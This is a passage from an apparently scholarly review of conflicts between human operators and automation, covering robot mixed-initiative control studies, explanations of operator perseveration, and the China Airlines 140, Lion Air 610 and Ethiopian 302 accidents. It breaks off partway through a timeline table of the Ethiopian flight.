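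Operators have resolved other conflicts. For example, most of the pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' study resolved one involving an autopilot disconnection. Conflict evidently does not prevent people from changing what they are doing when the relevant sign is where they are already looking.

### Robots and operators that keep taking control back

A search-and-rescue exercise at the University of Birmingham provides evidence from outside Toulouse. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, tested software that could switch a robot between manual driving and automatic navigation. The software compared the robot's speed toward its destination with that of an ideal driver. If the robot fell too far behind for long enough, the software switched modes. The operator could reverse the switch with a button.

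Twelve volunteers each drove a real robot through part of a university building under three conditions. In one they drove by hand throughout, in another only they could switch between manual and autonomous control, and in the third the software could switch too. They had to visit several rooms, memorize the positions of hazard signs and of stuffed animals representing victims, and mark them on a floor plan.

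| | Manual only | Operator switches | Operator or software switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish, seconds | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| Changes of control | None | 9.08 | 15.08 |
| Workload rating | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |

Control changed hands significantly more often when the software could intervene. The software started only 3.42 of the 15.08 changes, so operators started almost 12, compared with about nine when only they could switch. Many of the extra changes were probably operators taking back control that the software had just removed. Chiou and colleagues say that control went back and forth between the operators and the software, and that this confused operators about what they should do.

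The operators were not necessarily persevering, though. Some had driven closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others were trying to squeeze past a box that was not on the robot's map. The software classified both as poor progress and switched to automatic navigation. Operators who had not finished took control back, often because they had information that the software lacked. The software announced each change with an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen, so the operators could hardly have missed it. Operators can therefore take over repeatedly because they have good reason to disagree with the software, so counting takeovers does not measure perseveration.

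It is also uncertain how much these conflicts slow operators down, if at all. Operators took about 22 seconds longer on average when the software could intervene than when they alone decided, but the difference was not statistically significant. Runs with more switches by the software took longer, with a correlation of 0.681, though with 12 people the 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.18 to 0.90 (author's calculation). Chiou and colleagues suggest that the conflict may have slowed people down, or that the software may have intervened more often for those who were already doing badly. The data cannot separate these explanations because the software was designed to step in when performance dropped.

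An earlier simulation with the same software had a better result. The 16 participants finished in 374.2 seconds when both the operator and the software could switch, compared with 418.5 seconds when only the operator could. The software switched only 1.3 times per run on average, and the researchers believe it seldom intervened unnecessarily because operators stayed close to the planned route. Practice could also explain the improvement, since the same people had done the operator-only version seven months earlier. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that letting software take control is itself harmful.

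### Fewer conflicts, similar completion times

If conflict damages performance, reducing it should help. In two later experiments, researchers replaced the Birmingham software with versions designed to intervene more sensibly and counted the remaining conflicts.

One of them, *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, evaluates software that also uses information about the operator. Thirteen people tried both versions. Average conflicts per run fell from 9.92 to 4.77 and collisions from 1.23 to 0.23, but neither completion time nor workload changed significantly. The paper gives a p-value of 0.23 for the difference in collisions, which would not be significant, but this is probably a misprint because the reported test statistic of −2.266 corresponds to about 0.023.

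The other experiment used predictive software. Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, divided a simulated robot's route into areas and had the software choose whether manual or automatic driving would suit each area better. The researchers told participants that neither the operator nor the software had final authority. Participants were to say "conflict" whenever they overrode a decision, and the experimenter independently counted every override within two seconds of a switch by the software. Among the 14 people with usable data, the new software caused significantly fewer conflicts and gave a better user experience. Total time to complete the route did not differ significantly.

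Neither experiment found that people finished sooner when they had fewer conflicts, although samples of 13 and 14 could easily miss a modest effect. The fall in collisions is a stronger sign that conflict does harm, because an operator struggling for control might stop watching for obstacles. But the two versions of the software also made different decisions about when to drive, and better decisions could have reduced both conflicts and collisions without one causing the other.

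### Opposing forces on a steering wheel

Recent driving research measures conflict more directly, through the forces on the steering wheel. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues put 24 drivers in a simulator where the car had to overtake slower traffic on a two-lane road. In every automated run, the steering system failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered toward them without warning, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a collision.

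The drivers tried two arrangements. In shared control, the driver and the automation could turn the wheel at the same time. In traded control, a firm enough push on the wheel gave the driver full authority, and the automation gradually took over again once the driver had eased off for more than a second. Traded control is similar to the joystick arrangement in Toulouse.

Drivers reacted to the failure later under traded control and came closer to hitting the motorcyclist, measured by the time remaining before a collision. Part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement, because the researchers identified the driver's response differently in the two arrangements. They recorded a conflict whenever the driver and the automation applied opposing torques, or turning forces, above a set threshold. The amount of conflict did not differ detectably between the arrangements, so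 it is hard to attribute the more dangerous encounters under traded control to more conflict.

In runs with more conflict, drivers felt that the car understood them less. Yet under shared control, an exploratory analysis suggested that drivers felt more strongly that they had sufficient control when there was more conflict. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary, partly because all the drivers were young members of a university community. The experiment still contrasts usefully with the one in Toulouse, because the automation was wrong. When it steered toward the motorcyclist, the driver had to push against it to avoid a crash.

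Resistance can even help if it gives the operator information. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied people using a remote-controlled robot to grasp objects. Ordinary assistance, which blends the operator's command with the robot's, did worse than no assistance in one complex scenario. The paper's alternative makes the robot respond sluggishly when the operator moves away from the goal the robot has inferred, and more readily when the operator moves toward it. Across the tests, this improved both task performance and agreement between person and robot. Because the two improved together, the tests do not show whether better agreement caused the better performance.

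*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), a study of 24 people using an assistive robot, found that greater robot autonomy improved task performance but weakened participants' sense of being in control. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which users who could adjust how much the robot helped chose settings that performed worse than the best one, even after trying it.

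## Why operators persist instead of considering alternatives

Operators who keep repeating a failing action may have missed the signs that it is failing. Stress may have left them unable to change strategy, they may have too much to lose by stopping, or they may be acting sensibly on a false belief about the situation. More than one of these can be true of the same person, and designers need to know which ones are, because the remedies differ.

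### Narrowed attention

In 1959, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook (not the software researcher whose definition of conflict the Toulouse group uses) proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues people use. They first stop using the cues that matter least to their current task, so moderate stress can improve performance by shutting out distractions. As arousal rises further, they start to miss cues they need.

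An operator needs the video to steer a robot toward a label, but not the battery icon. Stress could therefore improve the operator's steering while making them less likely to notice the low battery, which is the reason to stop. An early Toulouse paper, *The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity*, similarly attributes perseveration in pilots to stress that impairs their ability to shift attention.

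People can also miss things in plain view. In change blindness, they miss a change to something already visible, such as a battery icon turning orange. In inattentional blindness, they do not notice something new, such as a message appearing below the icon. Inattentional deafness, the equivalent for sounds, is a serious problem for designers, who often choose sound for urgent warnings because operators can hear it wherever they are looking.

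Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness*, measured this deafness in 20 students doing a simplified air traffic control task. The students guided one or two aircraft along a corridor by calculating headings and choosing them from menus, and clicked on alerts that flashed beside stationary aircraft around the corridor. They also heard a tone about every four seconds. Most tones were low and needed no response, but one in five was a higher "alarm" that they had to report by pressing a button.

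The students failed to report 28.76 percent of the alarms when guiding one aircraft and 46.21 percent when guiding two. The researchers also varied the number of stationary aircraft to make the display more or less crowded, but this made no difference. Thinking seems to have taken up more of the students' attention than clutter did, so removing symbols from a busy screen might not make alarms easier to hear.

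The second aircraft always appeared halfway through a run, so fatigue could account for some of the increase. The students also had a reason to neglect the alarms, because the score on the screen counted mistakes in guiding the aircraft but not alarms. The pupil measurements are another reason for doubt, because pupils usually widen with mental effort but the students' pupils were narrower just before the alarms they missed. The researchers interpret this as a momentary lapse of attention, almost the opposite of a stressed operator concentrating too hard.

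Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a demanding task affects hearing. *The unnoticed zoo*, a paper on people who overlook animal sounds in music, describes one in which 21 of 28 people noticed an unexpected tone during an easy task, but only seven did during a harder one. Another team found no such effect in four experiments with sounds. For alarms in aircraft, *Improving auditory alarm sensitivity during simulated aeronautical decision-making* cites studies in simulators and real flight that support an explanation based on limited central mental resources.

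*P300 Event-Related Potential as an Indicator of Inattentional Deafness?* gives two common explanations for why pilots may not respond to an alarm they have heard. They may distrust a system that has produced many false alarms, or the noise may be so unpleasant that they silence it before working out what it means. Brain recordings suggest that these explanations are incomplete. In earlier studies that Causse and colleagues cite, a brain response called the P300, which reflects attention to an unusual event, was weaker when people missed an alarm. Someone who noticed the alarm and chose to ignore it would probably still show the response.

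Failure itself may also hold a person's attention. In *Examining post-error performance in a complex multitasking environment*, Lewis and Gutzwiller (2023) gave 33 students several flight-like tasks on a computer. One task was to enter a radio frequency within a time limit, which the researchers adjusted so that participants failed about half the time. Shortly afterwards, a new radio request appeared together with a red warning light. The light stayed red for only three seconds, while participants had ten seconds to enter the frequency, so the best response was to click on the light first and then enter the frequency.

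| Time between the first radio task and the new alerts | Warning lights missed after a failure | Warning lights missed after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 seconds | 36% | 21% |
| 1 second | 19% | 7% |

With gaps of two or three seconds, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Participants also clicked on the radio panel an average of 2.17 times after a failure, compared with 0.25 times after a success.

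The researchers could adjust the time limit, but they could not assign failures at random. Participants may have failed when they were already falling behind, and missed the light for the same reason. Some may have been finishing a half-entered frequency. The effect on missed lights faded within about two seconds, whereas perseveration can last for minutes. The effect might last longer if each new failure renewed it, as when a robot drives away every time the operator brings it back, but the experiment did not test repeated failures.

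Narrowed attention is a good explanation for persistence when operators never look at the relevant indicator. It is less helpful for cases like United 173, in which the captain heard and discussed the fuel readings but kept the aircraft circling.

### An impaired ability to change strategy

In *Momentary lapse of control*, Dehais and colleagues base their comparison of stressed operators with brain-damaged patients on a "cognitive continuum" that runs from normal to severely impaired thinking. Their explanation centers on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area toward the front and side of the brain that helps people plan and control their attention. It has four steps:

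1. Stress releases large amounts of dopamine and norepinephrine, two chemicals that regulate activity in this area.
2. In excess, these chemicals make the area's neurons fire less.
3. The operator becomes worse at updating information in working memory, holding back a dominant response and assessing other strategies.
4. Deeper brain areas that support automatic responses become more active, and the operator carries on with the original strategy by default.

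Automatic responses are fast and suit familiar emergencies, but they do not produce a new plan. If this account is right, a person could hear a warning, repeat it correctly and still fail to act on it.

The theory is hard to test because it covers so much. According to the paper, too little arousal also reduces activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, so boredom and overload can have the same result. The paper also suggests that interrupting people's work can cause a feeling of loss, which raises prefrontal activity and fixes their attention on the goal. The increase and decrease could happen in different parts of the prefrontal cortex or at different times, but the theory would have to specify where and when before a brain scan could provide evidence against it.

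Evidence from pilots is mostly indirect. The link between card-sorting errors and continued landings in bad weather comes from comparing different people, whereas the continuum is a claim about the same person becoming less flexible under stress. To test that claim, researchers would need to measure each pilot's flexibility at rest and under stress, then check whether the pilots whose flexibility fell most were the ones who persisted. Differences in age, reasoning ability or flying experience could also explain the correlation.

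*Flight experience and executive functions predict flight simulator performance in general aviation* (Causse, Dehais and Pastor, 2010) gives some reason to take these alternatives seriously. In the study, 24 private pilots took a set of mental tests and flew a simulated flight of about 45 minutes, during which a compass failed. Reasoning, working memory and flying experience predicted how far the pilots strayed from their route, but the ability to switch rules, measured by perseverative errors on the card test, did not (p = 0.90). However, staying on course is a different skill from knowing when to give up, and a sample of 24 could easily miss a modest link.

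The card test also measures several abilities at once, so a high error count does not show which one a pilot lacked. *A systematic narrative review of the involvement of executive functions in flying* (2024), which covers 12 studies and 856 pilots, explains that scores on such tests depend on several executive functions and on other mental skills. The review found that the ability to update working memory predicted critical decisions requiring flexibility, but that researchers had studied the other specific functions too little.

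### A landing decision in a brain scanner

In *Affective decision making under uncertainty during a plausible aviation task*, Causse, Péran and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 15 young adults, none of them pilots, while they made landing decisions. On each trial, the participant had 2.5 seconds to look at two diamond-shaped markers and decide whether to land or to go around, which means breaking off the approach and trying again. A landing would succeed if the markers were close to the center and fail if they were far from it. On ambiguous trials, the markers were in between and a landing had a 50 percent chance of success, although the participants did not know the odds.

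In half of the runs, participants also gained or lost money according to these rules:

| Decision | If landing was safe | If landing was unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Gain €5 | Lose €2 |
| Go around | Lose €5 | Lose €2 |

The researchers chose these payments to imitate real flying, where going around always has a downside. On an ambiguous trial, the expected payoff was a gain of €1.50 for landing and a loss of €3.50 for going around (author's calculation).

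With money at stake, participants landed on more of the ambiguous trials and decided faster. On these trials, participants who were worse at telling safe landings from unsafe ones had less activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. Causse and colleagues interpret the results as a shift from analytical "cold" reasoning to emotionally influenced "hot" reasoning.

The correlation does not show that reduced brain activity caused the risky choices. A participant who has worked out that landing pays better no longer needs to think hard about each ambiguous trial, and this could reduce activity in an area that supports reasoning. The paper comes close to this interpretation when it describes a "straightforward economical preprogrammed response strategy". The score for telling safe landings from unsafe ones is also hard to interpret, because the feedback on ambiguous trials was random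 and participants could not have predicted which landings would succeed.

Inferring a mental state from activity in one brain area is risky because each area takes part in many kinds of thinking. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex contributes to working memory, planning, attention and the control of emotion. Lower activity there could reflect a change in any of these, or just an easier decision, and need not mean that the person is deciding badly. A separate brain-imaging study of pilots' decisions to land in bad weather, *Higher Landing Accuracy in Expert Pilots is Associated with Lower Activity*, linked better performance to lower activity in another area, the caudate nucleus.

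The scans also do not clearly show that frontal areas switched off. The 2013 paper concludes that two frontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, did not respond to uncertainty when money was at stake, but its detailed results list both among the areas that did. The researchers had also expected activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area involved in emotion. They did not find it and concluded that strong emotion was probably not the main cause of the poorer decisions, which makes "hot" reasoning a doubtful description of what happened.

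The study is limited as evidence about perseveration because every trial was a new decision, so participants had no earlier plan to abandon. The researchers also did not vary stress separately from money and uncertainty.

Brain stimulation provides better evidence about causes because researchers change activity in an area instead of only observing it. Dehais and colleagues cite one experiment in which disrupting the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people take more risks, and another in which stimulating it made them less inclined to maximize personal gain. Risk-taking differs from inflexibility, but they also cite two small studies in which stimulation helped people switch between rules. They advise caution about these two studies, partly because responses to stimulation vary widely from person to person.

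### When a fixed focus helps

People need to ignore distractions while doing a task, but they also need to leave the task when something else becomes more important. Psychologists call this the stability-flexibility dilemma. An operator who stays with one task may therefore be making a normal trade-off rather than showing an impairment.

Stasch and Mack (2025), in *When automation fails*, studied this trade-off in 48 people, most of them students, who did four flight-like tasks at once. The main task was to keep a moving cursor centered with a joystick. Participants also watched for warning signals, changed radio frequencies and managed fuel. In some runs they controlled the cursor by hand, and in others automation did it. The automation was either fully reliable or failed half the time, and when it failed the participant had to take over.

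To encourage a stable focus, the researchers announced stormy weather, told participants to prioritize tracking, and gave higher scores for switching their gaze between tasks less often. To encourage flexibility, they announced good weather, told participants to treat all tasks equally, and gave higher scores for switching more often.

| Average result | Stable focus | Flexible focus |
|---|---|---|
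| Tracking error under manual control | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Correct responses to warning signals | 4.66 | 5.37 |
| Correct responses to radio calls | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| Deviation from ideal fuel level | 555 | 420 |
| Gaze switches between tasks | 403 | 478 |
| Workload rating | 11.28 | 11.84 |

In the first two seconds after an automation failure, participants tracked more accurately with a stable focus. They did worse on the other tasks. When the automation was reliable, overall performance was best with a flexible focus.

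A stable focus also helped when participants tracked by hand throughout, so the advantage in tracking was not specific to automation failures. Some improvement was to be expected, because participants had just received instructions to concentrate on tracking. The automation also failed by stopping the task, not by opposing the participant. A stable focus suits an operator who has to take over quickly, but it could be harmful to one who should give up control because the automation is right.

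A narrow scan alone does not show that an operator is impaired. In studies of conflict, researchers have taken long looks and infrequent switching between tasks as signs of stress or excessive concentration, but Stasch and Mack produced the same pattern with instructions and a scoring system. With a stable focus, their participants looked at the tracking task for longer at a time (an average of 452 milliseconds, compared with 295) and switched tasks less often, yet rated their workload as lower.

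### Incentives and commitment

A simpler explanation, suggested by the payments in the brain-imaging study, is that people persist because they lose something by stopping. In that study, landing never paid less than going around, even if a crash was certain. The researchers had told participants that safety was very important, so some may have knowingly chosen money over safety.

Pilots respond to money in a similar way. In *Reward and Uncertainty Favor Risky Decision-Making in Pilots*, 19 pilots did the same task and made riskier decisions when offered a financial incentive, especially when uncertainty was high. Their heart rates also rose when money was at stake.

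Real crews face a similar imbalance. Going around always takes extra time and fuel, while landing from a poor approach seldom ends in an accident. Causse and colleagues mention a now-defunct airline that paid passengers a dollar for every minute their flight was late. The airline ended the payments after a crew tried to land through a thunderstorm and crashed. Pilots can also have personal reasons to continue, and Dehais lists the sense of defeat among the pressures on a pilot who has to abandon a landing.

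Behrend, Dehais and Koechlin cite an industry figure that crews continued more than 97 percent of the approaches that airline guidelines required them to abandon. The figure does not explain why, but they name financial incentives, emotions and a lack of airline policy as contributing factors. Pilots may also learn from experience that continuing works.

Causse and colleagues also draw on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. According to this theory, people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. Suppose a person must choose between losing €100 for certain and taking an even chance of losing €220 or nothing. Many people would take the gamble, even though its expected loss is €110. A pilot who sees going around as a certain loss might continue for the same reason.

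The comparison with flying is imperfect because a crash is very unlikely. According to prospect theory, people often give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why they buy insurance. On that basis, a pilot should be especially keen to avoid a small risk of crashing. The theory can explain a risky landing more easily if the pilot treats the chance of a crash as zero, but then the mistake is in their estimate of the risk.

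Effort already spent and closeness to the goal could also make stopping harder. An operator who has spent three minutes positioning a camera may feel that leaving would waste the work, and one who has read half of a label may be eager to read the rest. The landing study did not test either effect, since each decision took seconds and was unrelated to the one before. Lewis and Gutzwiller's participants returned to a task they had just failed, but they had worked on it for only a few seconds.

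Continuing because the goal is near can be sensible. If the label needs ten more seconds and the robot can safely wait for a minute, the operator should finish reading. To show that past effort distorts the decision, researchers would have to keep the remaining work, the reward and the danger the same. For example, they could compare two groups of operators who each need 20 more seconds to read a label, where one group has already spent five seconds on it and the other three minutes. If the second group kept control of the robot more often, the effort already spent would be the likely reason.

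Commitment explains persistence better in people who understand what they are risking than in people who do not. The 2012 robot experiment gives this explanation little support, because the participants who noticed the low battery gave way to the automation.

### A reasonable action based on a false belief

An operator's action can look irrational only because the observer knows more than the operator does. An operator who wrongly thinks a robot is leaving because of a steering fault will bring it back, and may have no reason to consider alternatives. Experienced people under time pressure often act on the first response that fits the situation they recognize, without comparing options. This usually saves time, but it fails if they have misjudged the situation.

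This explanation places the fault mainly in the feedback and training that led the operator to the wrong belief. It fits the team testing the Ressac helicopter, who did not know how far the plan had progressed according to the software, and the pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' third conflict, who thought that a working autopilot had failed.

A false belief can also develop from accurate experience. If nine out of ten alarms from a system have been false, an operator who hears another, with no other information, should think it is probably false too. Ignoring it may still be a mistake if the danger is great and checking is easy. But the operator heard the alarm and could still change strategy, so a louder alarm would not help, though a system with fewer false alarms might.

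The main difficulty for this explanation is that repeated failure is itself evidence. Suppose an operator starts out thinking that there is a 10 percent chance that a robot is leaving because of a low battery and a 90 percent chance that it has a steering fault. A robot with a low battery always heads for base, while one with the fault does so half of the time. Each departure toward base then doubles the odds of a low battery:

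odds after n departures = (1/9) × 2ⁿ

The chance of a low battery is 18 percent after one departure and 64 percent after four (author's calculation, with invented figures). An operator who has not checked the battery by then is ignoring useful evidence.

The result depends on what the operator thinks a fault looks like. If the operator expects a faulty robot, like one with a low battery, to head for base every time, another departure provides no information about the cause, and the chance of a low battery stays at 10 percent. Researchers therefore need to find out what operators believe before calling repeated attempts unreasonable. They could pause a simulation during the conflict and ask what the operator thinks is happening. If they ask afterwards, the operator may report a belief constructed to explain their own actions.

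Beliefs also affect where people look. Someone who suspects a steering fault will watch the video to see how the robot responds, and has little reason to look at the battery indicator. An eye tracker would record the same narrow scan and unread battery indicator if stress had narrowed the operator's attention. When the operator suspects a steering fault, however, the false belief would have caused the narrow scan rather than resulted from it.

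### What happens if the operator learns the cause

The explanations make different predictions about an operator who has taken in a clear message, such as "Battery low: the robot is returning to base", and can repeat it correctly.

| Explanation | What the operator should do after taking in the message | What else would support the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowed attention | Let go, though they may still miss other indicators | Calm people using the same display find the cause without help |
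| Impaired ability to change strategy | Often continue, or let go and then take control again | Stress increases persistence even among people who can state the cause and the correct response |
| Incentives and commitment | Continue if finishing seems worth the risk | Persistence changes with the reward or the effort already spent, while stress and information stay the same |
| False belief | Let go once the message corrects the belief | Calm people with the same information and training also persist |

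If the message works, that is evidence that the operator was able and willing to change strategy. It would not show whether the operator had narrowed attention or a false belief, because the missing information would help in either case. To distinguish the two, researchers could show the same display to people with the same training who are not under stress. If these people quickly notice the battery and let the robot go, the display is probably adequate, and stress may have kept the original operators from using it. If they also bring the robot back, the display or the training is the more likely cause.

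A countermeasure that replaces the video with a message makes it harder to tell why operators persist, because it interrupts their focus and supplies the missing information at the same time. An experiment could separate the two effects by removing the video without explanation in one condition and adding the explanation while leaving the video in place in another. If a brief blank screen is enough to make operators look around and find the battery warning, their attention was probably the problem. If they look at the warning and still bring the robot back, they may have misunderstood it, been unable to change strategy or decided to take the risk.

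If operators continue after taking in the message, researchers can vary rewards and stress separately to find out why. An operator who lets the automation take over as soon as the bonus for finishing is removed was probably responding to the incentive. One who still retakes control of the robot, while saying that it ought to go home, fits the prefrontal account better. The landing study cannot separate these explanations because it has no condition that raises stress without changing the payments.

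An accurate message can also leave its meaning unclear, as when the captain of United 173 heard fuel readings in pounds. If someone had told him how many minutes of fuel were left and he had immediately turned toward the airport, that would have suggested he had misunderstood how little time there was. If he had repeated the warning and kept circling, a false belief about the fuel would no longer be a good explanation.

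## Accidents in which crews and automation opposed each other

In their 2012 paper on automation surprises, Pizziol and colleagues argue that crews can crash an airworthy aircraft by persisting in trying to solve a minor conflict, despite warnings, instead of switching to a more direct way of controlling the flight path. We can check this against official accident investigations, because flight recorders log control movements to the second. The description fits a 1994 crash at Nagoya fairly well, but fits the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the collision near Überlingen much less well.

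### China Airlines 140

On April 26, 1994, an Airbus A300 from Taipei was approaching Nagoya, Japan, at night in good visibility. The first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the go lever, a control on the throttles that starts a go-around. The flight history in Japan's official *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, 1996) gives the following sequence.

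| Seconds after the go lever | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | At about 1,070 feet, thrust increases and the aircraft soon levels off. The captain tells the first officer to disengage the mode |
| 13 | Both autopilots come on, with go-around mode still active |
| 13 to 31 | The stabilizer moves from −5.3° to −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit, while the elevators move nose-down |
| 43 | The autopilots are off again, but the stabilizer stays at −12.3° |
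| 57 | The captain takes control at about 510 feet, 1.8 km from the runway |
| 66 | The captain calls out "Go lever", thrust increases and the aircraft climbs steeply, while the stabilizer moves partway back, to −7.4° |
| 86 | The aircraft reaches about 1,730 feet and begins to dive |
| 100 | It hits the ground, killing 264 of the 271 people on board |

The stabilizer is the horizontal part of the tail, and the elevators are the hinged surfaces along its rear edge. The first officer's control column moved the elevators, while the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer. In go-around mode, the autopilot was programmed to climb away from the runway, but the crew wanted to land. According to the FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the autopilot drove the stabilizer toward its nose-up limit to compensate for the pilot's manual input. Pushing the column did not disconnect the autopilot in this mode. A light-aircraft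 pilot who "helps" an autopilot in altitude hold creates the same conflict.

The crew knew which mode they were in. The captain said "disengage it" and then warned the first officer about the mode twice. But they probably did not know how far the stabilizer had moved. They could have read its position from the trim wheel between the seats, but no alarm warned them directly that the aircraft was badly out of trim.

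The crew had two good alternatives. They could have disconnected the autopilots at once and trimmed the nose back down, or simply stopped resisting, let the aircraft climb away, and tried the approach again. The captain took over 44 seconds after the autopilots came on, which was enough time to press a disconnect button but not much time to work out an unfamiliar trim problem.

This accident comes closest of those in this section to the Toulouse description of perseveration. The crew kept trying to land when they knew that the aircraft was set to go around, and the first officer kept pushing against a heavy column. But the pushing also seemed to work. The aircraft had risen above its approach path, and the nose-down inputs gradually brought it back. For most of the conflict, the crew saw the approach improving while the stabilizer was making the aircraft harder to control. It was therefore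 hard for them to recognize that the action had stopped working, which is the first condition for calling persistence a failure.

The autopilots were also off for the last 57 seconds. The pilots were now opposing the stabilizer position the autopilots had left, and a crew who had just disconnected them might reasonably have thought the problem was over. The captain eventually abandoned the landing and went around. An A300's engines hang below its wings, so extra thrust pushes the nose up. Because the stabilizer was also still near its nose-up limit when the climb began, the aircraft pitched up until it stalled. Going around would have been safe a minute earlier, but by this point it was dangerous unless the crew corrected the trim first.

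The Japanese commission criticized the design of the flight-control computers, the pilots' errors and the training at China Airlines, FlightGlobal reported. According to *A306, vicinity Nagoya Japan, 1994*, it also concluded that the captain worsened the situation by taking over late. Airbus had already offered a modification to the computers but had labeled it "recommended" rather than "mandatory", and China Airlines planned to install it only when the computers needed repair. Other A300 crews had earlier reacted in the same way and got into similar trouble, which suggests that the design encouraged the behavior and makes it less likely that these two pilots were unusually rigid.

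### How MCAS worked

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when the angle of attack was too high. It worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were fully retracted. As originally delivered, it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

When the sensor's reading passed a threshold, MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose-down for up to about nine seconds. The pilots could stop or reverse this with electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS trimmed down again. Lowering the nose would normally reduce the angle of attack, and MCAS would then return the stabilizer to where it had been. If the sensor was stuck on a high reading, however, the crew could not bring the reading down by moving the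 nose, so MCAS could keep activating.

In Mercier and colleagues' terms for authority, the pilots and MCAS could each pre-empt the other. The pilots could take control of the stabilizer at any time, but MCAS could take it back five seconds later, and this could repeat indefinitely. To stop the cycle, the crew had to prevent MCAS from moving the stabilizer, either by extending the flaps or by using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim. Using the cutout switches also disabled the pilots' own trim switches, so they had to trim by turning a wheel by hand. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it acts only once and only if both sensors agree.

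### Lion Air 610 and the flight before it

On October 28, 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that was miscalibrated by 21 degrees. That evening, the aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta. The stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran from takeoff. The captain compared the instruments, decided that those on the left were wrong, and handed control to the first officer. Once the flaps were up, the aircraft trimmed itself nose-down each time the first officer stopped trimming up. After this happened three times, the first officer said the column was too heavy, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. The captain later turned it back on, but switched it off again when the problem returned. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed.

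This crew had never heard of MCAS and did not understand the conflict, but they noticed that the stabilizer was moving when it should not and ended the conflict with a general procedure for that problem. They also had help from a third pilot riding in the cockpit, which most crews do not have.

The next morning, another crew took off in the same aircraft, now operating as Lion Air 610. The previous captain had reported disagreeing instruments in the maintenance log but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the official Indonesian investigation, links this incomplete entry to the fault going unrepaired.

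MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times, according to AVweb's *Ethiopian Max Crash*. The captain countered by trimming up, which kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet for several minutes. The nose-down trimming stopped when the crew extended the flaps and began again after they retracted them. About a minute before the crash, the captain gave control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to cancel the nose-down trim. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

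Each of the captain's trim inputs had the intended effect, and the captain would have lost control sooner by stopping. The repeated trimming therefore only superficially resembles the behavior of the robot operators in Toulouse, who kept bringing back a robot that kept leaving. If the captain perseverated, it was by continuing to correct the trim without looking for a way to disconnect it.

The previous crew had used the cutout switches, so an alternative existed, and the second crew had several minutes to find it. It is harder to judge whether they had usable evidence. They could see and feel the trim moving, but the checklist that calls for the cutout switches described a stabilizer that moves continuously, while this one stopped whenever the captain trimmed and started again five seconds later. The stick shaker and the disagreeing airspeeds pointed to other checklists, and the first officer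 spent much of the flight looking for one of them.

The Indonesian investigators' final report listed nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). The investigators found that the pilots had never been told how to respond quickly to an MCAS malfunction (Euronews, 2019). In slides shown to the victims' families, they also listed deficiencies in the crew's communication and manual control, along with alerts and distractions in the cockpit (NDTV, *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*). Missing information explains more of the crew's conduct than perseveration does, but not all of it, because the crew on the previous evening lacked the same information about MCAS.

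### Ethiopian 302

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi on March 10, 2019. US regulators had already issued an emergency directive about repeated nose-down trim, and the airline had added it to the flight manual. Shortly after takeoff, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one stayed near 15. The stick shaker started and ran until almost the end of the flight. MCAS first activated 76 seconds after the shaker started, once the flaps were up.

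The table's timings come from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of the Ethiopian investigation. The stabilizer scale runs from 0, fully nose-down, to 17, with neutral at about 4.

| Time after first activation | What happened | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS trims down for 9 seconds; the captain pulls with about 90 pounds of force | 2.1 |
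| 0:14 | The captain trims up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 0:22 | MCAS trims down again; the captain trims up for 9 seconds and cuts it short | 2.3 |
| 0:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew use the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 0:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, without effect | 2.3 |
| 1:47 | The first officer tries the hand wheel and reports that it is not working | 2.3 |
| 3:11 | With the electric trim back on, the crew try to engage the autopilot and make two short trim-up inputs | 2.3 |
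| 3:21 | MCAS trims down for 5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 3:44 | The recording ends | |

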